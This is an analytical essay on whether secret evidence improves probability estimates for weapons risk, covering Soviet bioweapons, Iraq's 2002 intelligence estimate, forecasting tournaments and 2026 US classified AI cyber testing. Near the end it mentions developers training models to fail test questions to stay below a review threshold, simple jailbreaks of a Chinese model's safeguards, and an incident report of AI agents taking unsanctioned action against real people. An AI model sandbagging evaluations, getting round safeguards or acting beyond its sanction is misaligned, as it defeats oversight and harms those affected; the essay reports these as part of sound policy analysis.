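Cleared analysts were fairly confident that a programme existed but much less sure of its size. In March 1980 the DIA thought its evidence pointed strongly to illegal stocks, but it couldn't confirm production. An October 1981 summary described an active programme at Sverdlovsk only as "possible", a weaker judgment than the interagency committee's the year before. By 1986 the DIA was publicly describing an effort too large for any peaceful purpose.

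Two defectors revealed that even this was an understatement. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the whole organisation, followed in autumn 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). According to Wright's *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand staff, disguised as a commercial organisation called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest of its kind and notes that the Soviet Union was greatly expanding it when it signed the treaty. Internal papers that Hoffman (2010) published show Soviet leaders discussing how to cover up the programme while Britain and the United States protested.

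Pasechnik spent several years in a British safe house, and no newspaper identified him until 1994. An open panel convened in 1991 would have lacked testimony that British intelligence had received two years earlier.

Some of the missing facts were about where production took place. After the accident, the Soviet Union built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which a US team could not visit until 1995. The State Department doubted that production was continuing at Sverdlovsk, and it may have been right about that site even though production continued elsewhere. If the organiser asked a cleared panel only whether "the programme" was active, the panel could easily confuse whether one site was still producing with whether any site was.

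The defectors also had gaps in their knowledge. Many of the people who later talked came from the civilian part of the programme, where even managers weren't told about the highest-level decisions. Alibek doubted that the Soviet Union could have made large amounts of the yellow rain toxins without his knowledge, but Tucker points out that military and other ministries ran parts of the programme that Alibek didn't know about.

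Underestimating the programme's size affects a model's estimate of what a state could do in a war. It can also affect models of terrorism, since a state that employs thousands of weapons specialists may later lose control of some of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a modeller who assumed its programme had been small would have greatly underestimated how many specialists another government or an armed group could recruit.

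### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, many outside specialists suspected that Saddam Hussein had kept some chemical or biological weapons. A few disagreed, including Scott Ritter, a former United Nations inspector who argued that inspections in the 1990s had eliminated nearly all of them. Specialists were more divided over nuclear weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that the agency's inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

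US intelligence agencies had taken a much firmer view in a classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the biological case rested on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile weapons factories. The Germans passed on his reports but gave American officials almost no chance to question him. The agencies cited other sources for the factories, but the DIA had already labelled one of them a fabricator. Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the main nuclear conclusion.

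After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and found only some old chemical munitions. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. In 2011 Curveball admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up his story.

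This is the clearest of the five cases in which secret evidence did harm. Outsiders who suspected that Iraq had kept old weapons were also wrong, but they had less reason to be certain. With access to Curveball's reports, an outsider who might have put the chance at 60 per cent would have had grounds to put it at 90.

The error would have affected the node for what an adversary already possesses. Counting related sources separately makes such an error larger, and the many Curveball reports that reached Washington all came from one man. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a factory exists, and that one credible report triples the odds. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 81, raising the chance to 95 per cent. If all four come from the same person, the odds only triple, and the chance is 43 per cent.

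The agencies also published a less cautious, unclassified version the same month. It left out many of the phrases that marked statements as judgments, as well as the names of the agencies that disagreed. Readers could not tell that the government's own centrifuge experts doubted the claim about the tubes.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, American analysts wondered which "Nth country" would come next. Many people outside the weapons laboratories believed that the bomb depended on a secret that someone could hand to another country on a few sheets of paper, in which case classification would be a strong barrier. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, whose staff knew the secrets, decided to test how much protection they gave. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and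 History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it asked whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified information.

The laboratory recruited three physicists with recent doctorates and no background in weapons. They needed clearances because their own design would be Restricted Data, but they had to avoid classified material. The work was planned for one year but ran from spring 1964 to spring 1967, and took about three person-years. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the reviewers judged the design credible. The government still withholds most of the details.

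The result informs only one node, the chance that a state's scientists can complete a design without access to secrets. Anyone who assumed that classification kept that chance low would have underestimated it. But one success is too little evidence to estimate the probability precisely. If a modeller starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, one success in one attempt raises the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, but leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.22.

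The laboratory had also chosen its people carefully. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same work, the project's supervisor suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A modeller should therefore apply the result to a talented, well-supported team, not a typical armed group. The experiment tested only the design step, so it gives no probability for the other steps a country would have to complete.

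Unlike the other four cases, this one had a question set in advance and a result that people who knew the secrets could judge at once. It still needed both groups, because the three physicists showed what could be designed from open sources but didn't know whether their design would work until cleared weapons designers told them.

### How much weight five cases can bear

Cleared analysts were right about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the existence of a Soviet programme, and wrong about Iraq and probably yellow rain. These cases are a poor guide to how often cleared analysts are right, because the disputes are famous partly because somebody important was wrong.

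Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret evidence corrects an outsider's mistake in 300 out of 1,000 assessments, creates a new mistake in 50 and makes no difference in the rest. If 1 per cent of the corrections and 6 per cent of the new mistakes become famous, there will be three famous cases of each kind. Someone who read only those cases would conclude that secret evidence causes mistakes as often as it corrects them, although it corrects them six times as often. Different rates of publicity could instead make secret evidence look much better than it is.

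The cases also come from places that outsiders eventually got into. Researchers could check the Sverdlovsk claims because the Soviet government collapsed, and the Iraqi claims because an invading army overthrew Iraq's government. Claims about countries that remain closed may be right more or less often than these. The Cold War cases are also not independent of each other. The same US agencies made the accusations about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, Meselson was a leading critic of both, and Alibek's testimony bears on all three Soviet disputes.

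Even so, a single clear case can refute a general rule. Iraq shows that access to secrets does not always improve a judgment, and the Soviet programme shows that open experts can miss something very large. In the Soviet cases, secrecy hid decisive facts from outsiders and sometimes from American intelligence. In the disputes over yellow rain and Iraq, secrecy also kept weak evidence from people who might have challenged it.

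Cleared officials disagreed with each other about Sverdlovsk, yellow rain and Iraq, and in each dispute at least some of the dissenters' doubts now look justified. The disagreement over Iraq was the most useful warning available in 2002, and a single agreed number would have hidden it. An organiser should therefore ask the cleared team to report how much its members disagree and whether the people closest to the evidence are among the doubters.

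## Does access to secrets improve probability estimates?

Historians have been able to check too few disputes to establish how often secret evidence helps. Forecasting tournaments provide many more cases, because their organisers ask hundreds of questions and score most of the answers within a year. One tournament led to the widely repeated claim that talented amateurs beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30 per cent. If the same were true of the questions in a weapons risk model, an organiser could recruit talented amateurs instead of experts with clearances.

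### Where the 30 per cent came from

The figure comes from *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post article of 1 November 2013 in which David Ignatius criticised the NSA's mass collection of communications. Citing an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project, he wrote that top forecasters from universities and elsewhere had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data.

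The Good Judgment Project was one of five teams in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran from 2011 to 2015. Its leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year they named the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters" and put them together in groups.

People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. The finished paper can't have been the column's source. It covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of them had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius may have seen partial results, or results from the previous year.

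The claim also changed as it was repeated. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat the analysts' prediction market by "25 or 30 percent". In 2017, Mellers and colleagues wrote that *superforecasters* had outperformed analysts by roughly that much. But Goldstein and colleagues had no group made up only of superforecasters, and Good Judgment has since corrected the wording on its website.

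### What the score measures

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for each possible outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance of happening, and therefore a 20 per cent chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If it doesn't, the score is 1.28. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst score, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5.

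Even an ideal forecaster rarely gets zero. If the events to which someone gives a probability of p happen exactly that often, the average score is

p × 2(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 2p² = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.32 for someone who is always 80 per cent sure, which Kokotajlo places near the middle of the tournament's field. For someone who is always 93 per cent sure it is 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

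Goldstein and colleagues averaged the daily scores for each question, then averaged over the questions. Good Judgment's best method scored about 0.15 and the analysts' market about 0.23, a gap of 34.7 per cent when calculated from the unrounded scores. On the tournament's scale, an ideal forecaster who was always 92 per cent sure would score 0.15, and one who was always 87 per cent sure would score 0.23. The gap is useful, but it doesn't mean the volunteers were right a third more often.

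Averaging daily scores can also reward exaggeration. For example, an event might have a 50 per cent chance of happening on the first day of a two-day question, and no chance on the second. If it happens, the question closes and only the first day counts. If it doesn't, the forecaster answers zero on the second day, which halves the average error. An honest first-day answer of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.375, while an answer of 0.67 has a better (lower) expected score of 0.33. Good Judgment's volunteers knew they would be scored this way, while traders in the market were rewarded under a different rule. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scoring, though nobody has measured how much.

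### The same crowd with different arithmetic

The analysts' forecasts came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. Participants bought and sold shares that paid out if an event happened, and the price served as the group's probability. Good Judgment's best method, "All Surveys Logit", combined probabilities that forecasters stated directly. It gave more weight to forecasters with a good record, relevant expertise and certain psychological test results, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

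That last step makes sense because if several people each hold different evidence and each arrive at 70 per cent, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. The classified market had no adjustment for this. One way to adjust is to square the odds, which turns 2.33 to 1 (70 per cent) into 5.44 to 1 (84 per cent).

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha Yagudin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the different arithmetic probably explains part of the gap. Its main evidence is that Good Judgment also ran a prediction market for its volunteers.

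| Forecasts | Classified access | How combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's best method | No | Weighted and adjusted | 0.15 |
| Intelligence agencies' market | Yes | Market price | 0.23 |
| Good Judgment's market | No | Market price | About the same as the agencies' market |
| Good Judgment's simple average | No | Equal weights | Notably worse than the agencies' market |

The amateurs' advantage more or less disappears when both groups' forecasts come from prediction markets. Goldstein and colleagues had also picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, and the best of many methods is likely to look a little better than it is. They replied that several of Good Judgment's other methods came within 2 per cent of it, so luck in the choice is a minor worry.

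In reply to the argument about arithmetic, Tim Oliver, commenting on the review, pointed out that the winning pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, so a more select group might have won by more. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler add that in the following year a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as All Surveys Logit. If that had also been true a year earlier, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts when both groups used a market. But this comparison combines results from two years with different questions, and it compares the best 2 per cent of one crowd with the whole of another. The agencies could have selected their own best 2 per cent, which would have been about 86 people.

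Analysts who could read secrets did no better in a market than volunteers who couldn't, so access didn't give the analysts a clear advantage. But the two groups differed in other ways. The volunteers received gift cards for a year's work, and many had taken a short course in probability, while the analysts traded for points alongside their normal jobs. Secrets may have helped the analysts about as much as these differences helped the volunteers.

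### Why classified markets have too few traders

Trading in a classified prediction market requires a clearance, a terminal on the right network and free time at work. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the agencies' market attracted about 4,300 people and 190,000 forecasts between 2010 and 2020, or around 50 forecasts a day across all open questions. Only several hundred people took part regularly.

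A market price changes only when somebody trades. If the one participant who has read an important report is on leave, the price ignores the report. Software can at least ensure that a trader always finds someone to trade with. Under the rule that both markets used, pushing an event's price down from P to P′ costs

b × ln(P ÷ P′)

points, where b is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the price is 0.60 and a trader with 300 points has just read a secret report that justifies 0.20. If b is 1,000, getting there would cost about 1,100 points, and the trader's 300 move the price only to 0.44. If b is 100, the trader needs just 110 points, but a badly informed trader could use 300 to push the price down to 0.03. In a busy market other people would soon correct either price. In a quiet one, it may stay wrong for weeks.

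Trading on compartmented evidence can also leak information about it. If only one person has access, a sudden large trade by that person would let everyone else infer that the evidence exists and roughly what it implies.

The market may not have measured expert opinion either. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, notes in a comment on the Yagudin review that participants chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. A market result is therefore weak evidence of how well specialists do on their own subject, which is what an organiser recruiting for a particular node needs to know.

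Hardly anyone used the forecasts. An official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates ever cited them, and the funding ran out in 2020. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 60 per cent blamed bureaucratic incentives and 56 per cent blamed a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Of the 18 who gave an opinion on where a future platform should run, nine wanted it to be unclassified, six wanted one platform of each kind, and three wanted it to be purely classified. The interviewees knew these platforms well and may not have been typical of intelligence staff.

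### Intelligence reports against the market

In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the classified market with the agencies' ordinary written reports. They turned statements from 41 reports, which the agencies regarded as among their best, into 99 questions for the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied.

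The market's average error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416, where an error of 0.3 means giving a probability of 70 per cent to what happened. Traders could use news that came out after the reports were written, but when the readers updated the reports' implied probabilities for current events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also no larger for older reports.

This comparison tests two ways of using restricted evidence. It can't show whether access to secrets improves estimates, because both sides had access. David Mandel argued in 2019 that it also fails to test the two methods properly. Each reader had to state a personal forecast before estimating what the report implied, and the two answers correlated at 0.52. Across the five readers, accuracy on one task correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on the other. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared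 the market with five individual analysts. The readers' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, were not significantly less accurate than the market's.

The correlations are weaker evidence of contamination than they look. A reader's opinion and a good report should agree to some extent because both describe the same world. The readers also judged different sets of questions, and someone who was given harder questions would do badly at both tasks. But Mandel's doubt about the method is sound, because the reports were often too vague to yield a number. Where at least two people had read a report, their estimates of what it implied differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of 83 questions. An organiser who wants probabilities from cleared analysts should ask for them directly rather than try to infer them later from written reports.

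The study contains another result that matters more for a cleared panel. The readers gave personal forecasts both before and after reading each report.

| How the reader's forecast moved | Became more accurate | Became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the report's implied probability | 72 | 81 |
| Away from it | 32 | 5 |

Reading the classified reports improved 113 forecasts and worsened 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The readers were cleared analysts who may already have known many of the secrets, so the benefit for a newcomer could be larger. Moving a forecast towards a report's conclusion didn't make it more accurate. Readers who moved away from the conclusion were usually right, apparently because they had found evidence in the report that its authors had weighed badly. There were only 37 such cases, and the study wasn't designed to look for them, but they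 support giving a panel the underlying evidence and not just an agency's conclusion.

Both the market and the reports overestimated how likely events were. Of the 15 events that the market gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance, 4 happened. The reports did little better, with 8 out of 24. If cleared experts overestimate the probability of each step in a chain in the same way, the errors multiply. Three steps that each have a true probability of 0.3 have a combined probability of 0.027, but experts who put each at 0.7 would get 0.343, almost 13 times as much.

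### The effect of the word "secret"

Access could also make an estimate worse if people trust secret evidence too much. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on this. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, people read two real government policy papers from 1995, since released, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers write in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* (The New York Times) that people rated identical material as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret. People also thought decisions were wiser when officials had based them on secret information.

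It is reasonable to trust secret information a little more, since governments have some reason to hide what is valuable, but it is a mistake to trust the "secret" label more than the evidence supports. Suppose an expert gives a capability a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a report that ought to double the odds. The new estimate should be 33 per cent. If the label impresses the expert into quadrupling the odds, the estimate will be 50 per cent, and the model's total risk will be 1.5 times what it should be.

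The experiments measured how people rate documents, not how well they forecast. Goldstein and colleagues suggested the heuristic as one possible reason for the classified market's poor performance, but they could not separate it from the other explanations. People who handle secrets every day may be less impressed by them than the participants in an experiment, but they may also have spent their careers among colleagues who treat public sources as second-rate.

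### How a weapons node differs

The tournament's questions concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers chose questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent. A node in a weapons model might represent the probability that a group completes a difficult technical step, given that it has completed the earlier ones. If no group ever completes those earlier steps, nobody can check the estimate against an outcome.

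Secrets should matter more for a node about whether a technical process works than for many political questions. Those often depend on decisions that foreign leaders haven't yet made, so there is no secret to learn, and newspapers cover much of the rest. Whether a process works is already a fact. Someone who has tried it in a closed programme knows the answer, while even a skilled forecaster may not be able to work it out from public evidence. Yagudin and colleagues think that subject knowledge could matter much more in machine learning than in geopolitics, though they put only 40 per cent confidence in this view. They found surprisingly few studies comparing experts with skilled amateurs in any field. In the best of these, on health questions, the two groups did about equally well.

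Brier scores are also a poor guide to accuracy about rare events. Someone who answers q when the true probability is p will on average score

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

so the penalty for the error is 2(q − p)². Answering 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 costs 0.02 and makes a model's total risk 20 per cent too high. Answering 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 costs only 0.00016, although it makes the total ten times too low. If a tournament asked 139 independent questions about events that each had a 1 per cent chance, there would be a one in four chance that none happened, and the forecaster who had answered 0.1 per cent would win. A crowd could therefore lead the rankings in a tournament like IARPA's and still be useless at the probabilities on which a catastrophic risk model depends.

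The findings about method probably carry over to a panel of cleared experts better than the finding about access. Kokotajlo notes that people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill. Weighting people by their record, training them in probability and combining their separate answers should therefore help such a panel. But the training worked on people who could learn from hundreds of scored questions, and weapons specialists seldom find out whether they were right. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the US intelligence agencies didn't systematically score their estimates even where they could have.

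### A test that isolates access

To measure how access to secrets affects probability estimates, an organiser would have to ask the same experts the same questions with and without a packet of classified evidence. The experts would need clearances but should not already know the evidence in the packet. Such people are fairly easy to find because the need-to-know rule has kept most cleared experts from seeing evidence held in other programmes.

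Each expert would first answer every question from public evidence. The organiser would then randomly split each expert's questions in half. For one half, the expert would read the classified packet and answer again. For the other, the expert would read a further public packet of similar length and answer again. Without this comparison, the organiser could mistake the benefit of reconsidering the questions for the benefit of secrets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.27 with more public reading and to 0.21 with the classified packet. The secrets would then account for 0.06 of the 0.09 improvement.

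The test questions should resemble the model's nodes and have answers that someone knows or can find out. Agencies could use old intelligence disputes that they later settled, such as whether a foreign programme had reached a certain stage by a certain year. Government laboratories could add questions about experiments they are about to run, which nobody can answer from memory. These questions would test judgments of technical difficulty far better than questions about elections. They would still leave out the rarest events, so good results would be most useful for nodes with moderate probabilities.

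The test would need many questions. If the benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, a true average benefit of 0.06 would be statistically significant only about half the time with 100 questions, and about 80% of the time with 200. Adding experts wouldn't make up for having too few questions, because a misleading packet would mislead all of them. A single agency may not have 200 suitable questions, so several might have to pool theirs.

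The organiser should choose the method of combining answers before seeing any results, and use it for both sets. That would avoid the main dispute over Goldstein's study. The organiser could also give some experts only the agency's conclusions and others the evidence behind them, to check whether the pattern among Stastny and Lehner's readers was real.

The same data would show whether experts trust secrets too much. If someone moves from 0.2 to 0.6 after reading a packet, the organiser can calculate how the halfway answer, 0.4, would have scored. If halfway answers would have scored better overall, the experts are giving the secrets too much weight, and the organiser could shrink the panel's later revisions by a similar amount.

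## Who can check a secret estimate

An agency could use such a test to find out whether its cleared experts deserve trust, but only people inside the secure system could run it. Someone who reads "2 per cent a year" in a public risk model can't see how many members the panel had, or whether most of the evidence came from a single informant. If the panel confused the risk per attempt with the risk per year, the published number would look just as plausible. The agency could answer these questions, but it may have a programme to defend, which could bias its answers.

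Critics of a secret panel can't read the papers it used and argue for a different number, as critics of an open panel can, so they can only distrust the agency in general. People who already trust the agency will probably accept its figure and others will ignore it, so even a very good estimate may change few minds.

The order that set up the US government's 2026 tests of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) is public, but the test tasks, the pass mark and most of the results are secret.

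### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

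Read literally, the order lets the NSA director decide where the threshold lies but doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets the order to mean that the agencies' benchmarking process determines the threshold and the director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

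The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the release to them may come well before the public release.

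The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define "covered" too narrowly, or the review is too short.

Under the order, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd (2026) took this to mean the NSA director decides what to share, though that isn't quite explicit in the order. The order also doesn't specify whether a developer receives a full report, a score or only a yes or no. Hickok presumes that participating companies will learn their own models' scores, but notes that staff without clearances may not.

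A company that submits many models will learn part of the secret anyway. Suppose four of its models score 55, 62, 71 and 78 on the company's own test, and the government designates only the last two. The company can infer that the threshold lies between 62 and 71 on that test. A university researcher or a new company that has never submitted a model learns nothing.

The benchmark measures what a model can do and does not estimate the probability of harm, so two models with very different risks could get the same score and the same designation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 groups a year want to use a model in an attack, and that either model would give a group a 30 per cent chance of success. The first model's safeguards stop all but 5 per cent of the groups, while anyone can download the second and remove its safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is 40 × 0.05 ×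 0.3 = 0.6 a year with the first model and 40 × 0.3 = 12 a year with the second.

A benchmark score is also easier to check than a probability, because a second team can rerun the test. Reviewers can't rerun an expert's judgment about how attackers will behave, so to check a classified probability they would have to go through the evidence and reasoning behind it.

### The halt in public evaluations

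The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the main public source of US government test results. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, drawing on several sources, reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models. Hsiao (2026) repeated the news the next day in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, and Budd's letter of 26 June cites the Journal's article, so neither independently confirms it.

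Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science director, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The complete halt lasted about six weeks, if the instruction came in the first days of June. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. Its next evaluation, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, came out on 17 July, nine days after the centre finished it, according to CAISI (2026). A joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) followed in July, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September. The administration doesn't appear to have explained why publication resumed.

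The new reports are detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and describes its methods in appendices. It places models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with an even chance would have a 91 per cent chance (odds of 10 to 1) after gaining 400 points. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Naming the test lets other researchers compare their own results.

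Every model NIST lists as the subject of an evaluation since June is Chinese. American models appear in these reports as points of comparison. The halt may still apply to American models, but this pattern doesn't prove it, because most of the evaluations the centre published in the year before the order also seem to have been of Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency either.

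Outsiders can check the reports on Chinese models because anyone can download the models. Twelve days after CAISI's report on GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's maker, which is a reason for others to repeat the tests. They can do so with GLM-5.3, but not with an unreleased American model.

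CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its public work is therefore spread over three names. The latest change fits a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Some experts consider that switch more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

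### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy asked for the text of the voluntary framework on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group argues that officials are choosing which companies may release models and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It calls the system a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

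The government first sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. On 15 September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the group.

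Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. The framework, dated 31 July, takes up seven pages, and a draft executive order from May takes up another seven. The other 46 pages are 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

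The earliest of the 28 messages listed in the index dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials therefore seem to have approved partners before they finished writing the rules, and outsiders can't tell what criteria they used.

The framework may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it isn't clear why officials keep this quiet. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't say which companies were taking part. If a secret assessment can delay a product, an error in it could cost a company a great deal or let a dangerous model onto the market.

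### The case for secrecy

Hickok opposes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark has a purpose. An adversary who saw the tests could work out which methods of attack the government can and can't detect. Detailed results might also help an attacker choose the best model for a task. Developers could train a model on published test questions, which would raise its score without making it much more capable. A developer that wanted to avoid a 30-day review could teach a model to fail a few questions and score just below a published threshold.

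Secrecy can also give people time to respond. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months, while the government asked the companies to pause. The drawback was that organisations relying on vulnerable encryption didn't hear the NSA's public warning to upgrade until December.

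The worry that AI models will train on test questions justifies hiding the questions, but not everything else. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI to test how AI models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, is a useful example. FedScoop reports that Scale holds back the test data so that AI models can't learn it, but has described the 600 questions in general terms and published overall results for about 30 models. The models were about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The NSA could similarly keep its cyber tasks secret and publish results for models already on the market, with a description of the method.

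The threshold is harder to publish safely because some developers might aim just below it. But a secret threshold leaves honest developers unsure when to ask for a review. Secret tasks would make a public threshold much harder to exploit, since developers would have to guess how their models would score.

### Errors that outsiders would catch

Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of the tasks in a classified benchmark, but a faulty scoring program misses one success in five, so the recorded score is 64 per cent. If the threshold is 70 per cent, the NSA doesn't designate the model. A rival or an academic could notice that their own results were higher if the test were public, but when it is secret the developer might be the only outsider who suspects a mistake. The developer has little reason to complain about an error that spares it a review.

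Researchers also lose a common baseline. If two teams use different private tests and reach different estimates of uplift, readers can't easily tell whether the teams disagree about attackers or measured the AI systems differently. Public scores from one government laboratory would remove some of that confusion, even if the test wasn't perfect.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published much more about American models. Its report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes how two OpenAI models each took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, which gives the public an outside check on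 the company's judgment.

The report also gives reasons to discount the result. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A risk modeller can therefore treat the test as evidence about attacks on an undefended network, and use a lower probability for a company with an alert security team. If a classified test had the same setup error, outsiders would hear at most that the model was "covered".

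UK AISI has also published an incident report about one of its cyber tests, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Few agencies would volunteer this about a classified test. But the British government chooses what to publish, and readers can't know which results it has kept back.

### What different reviewers could find

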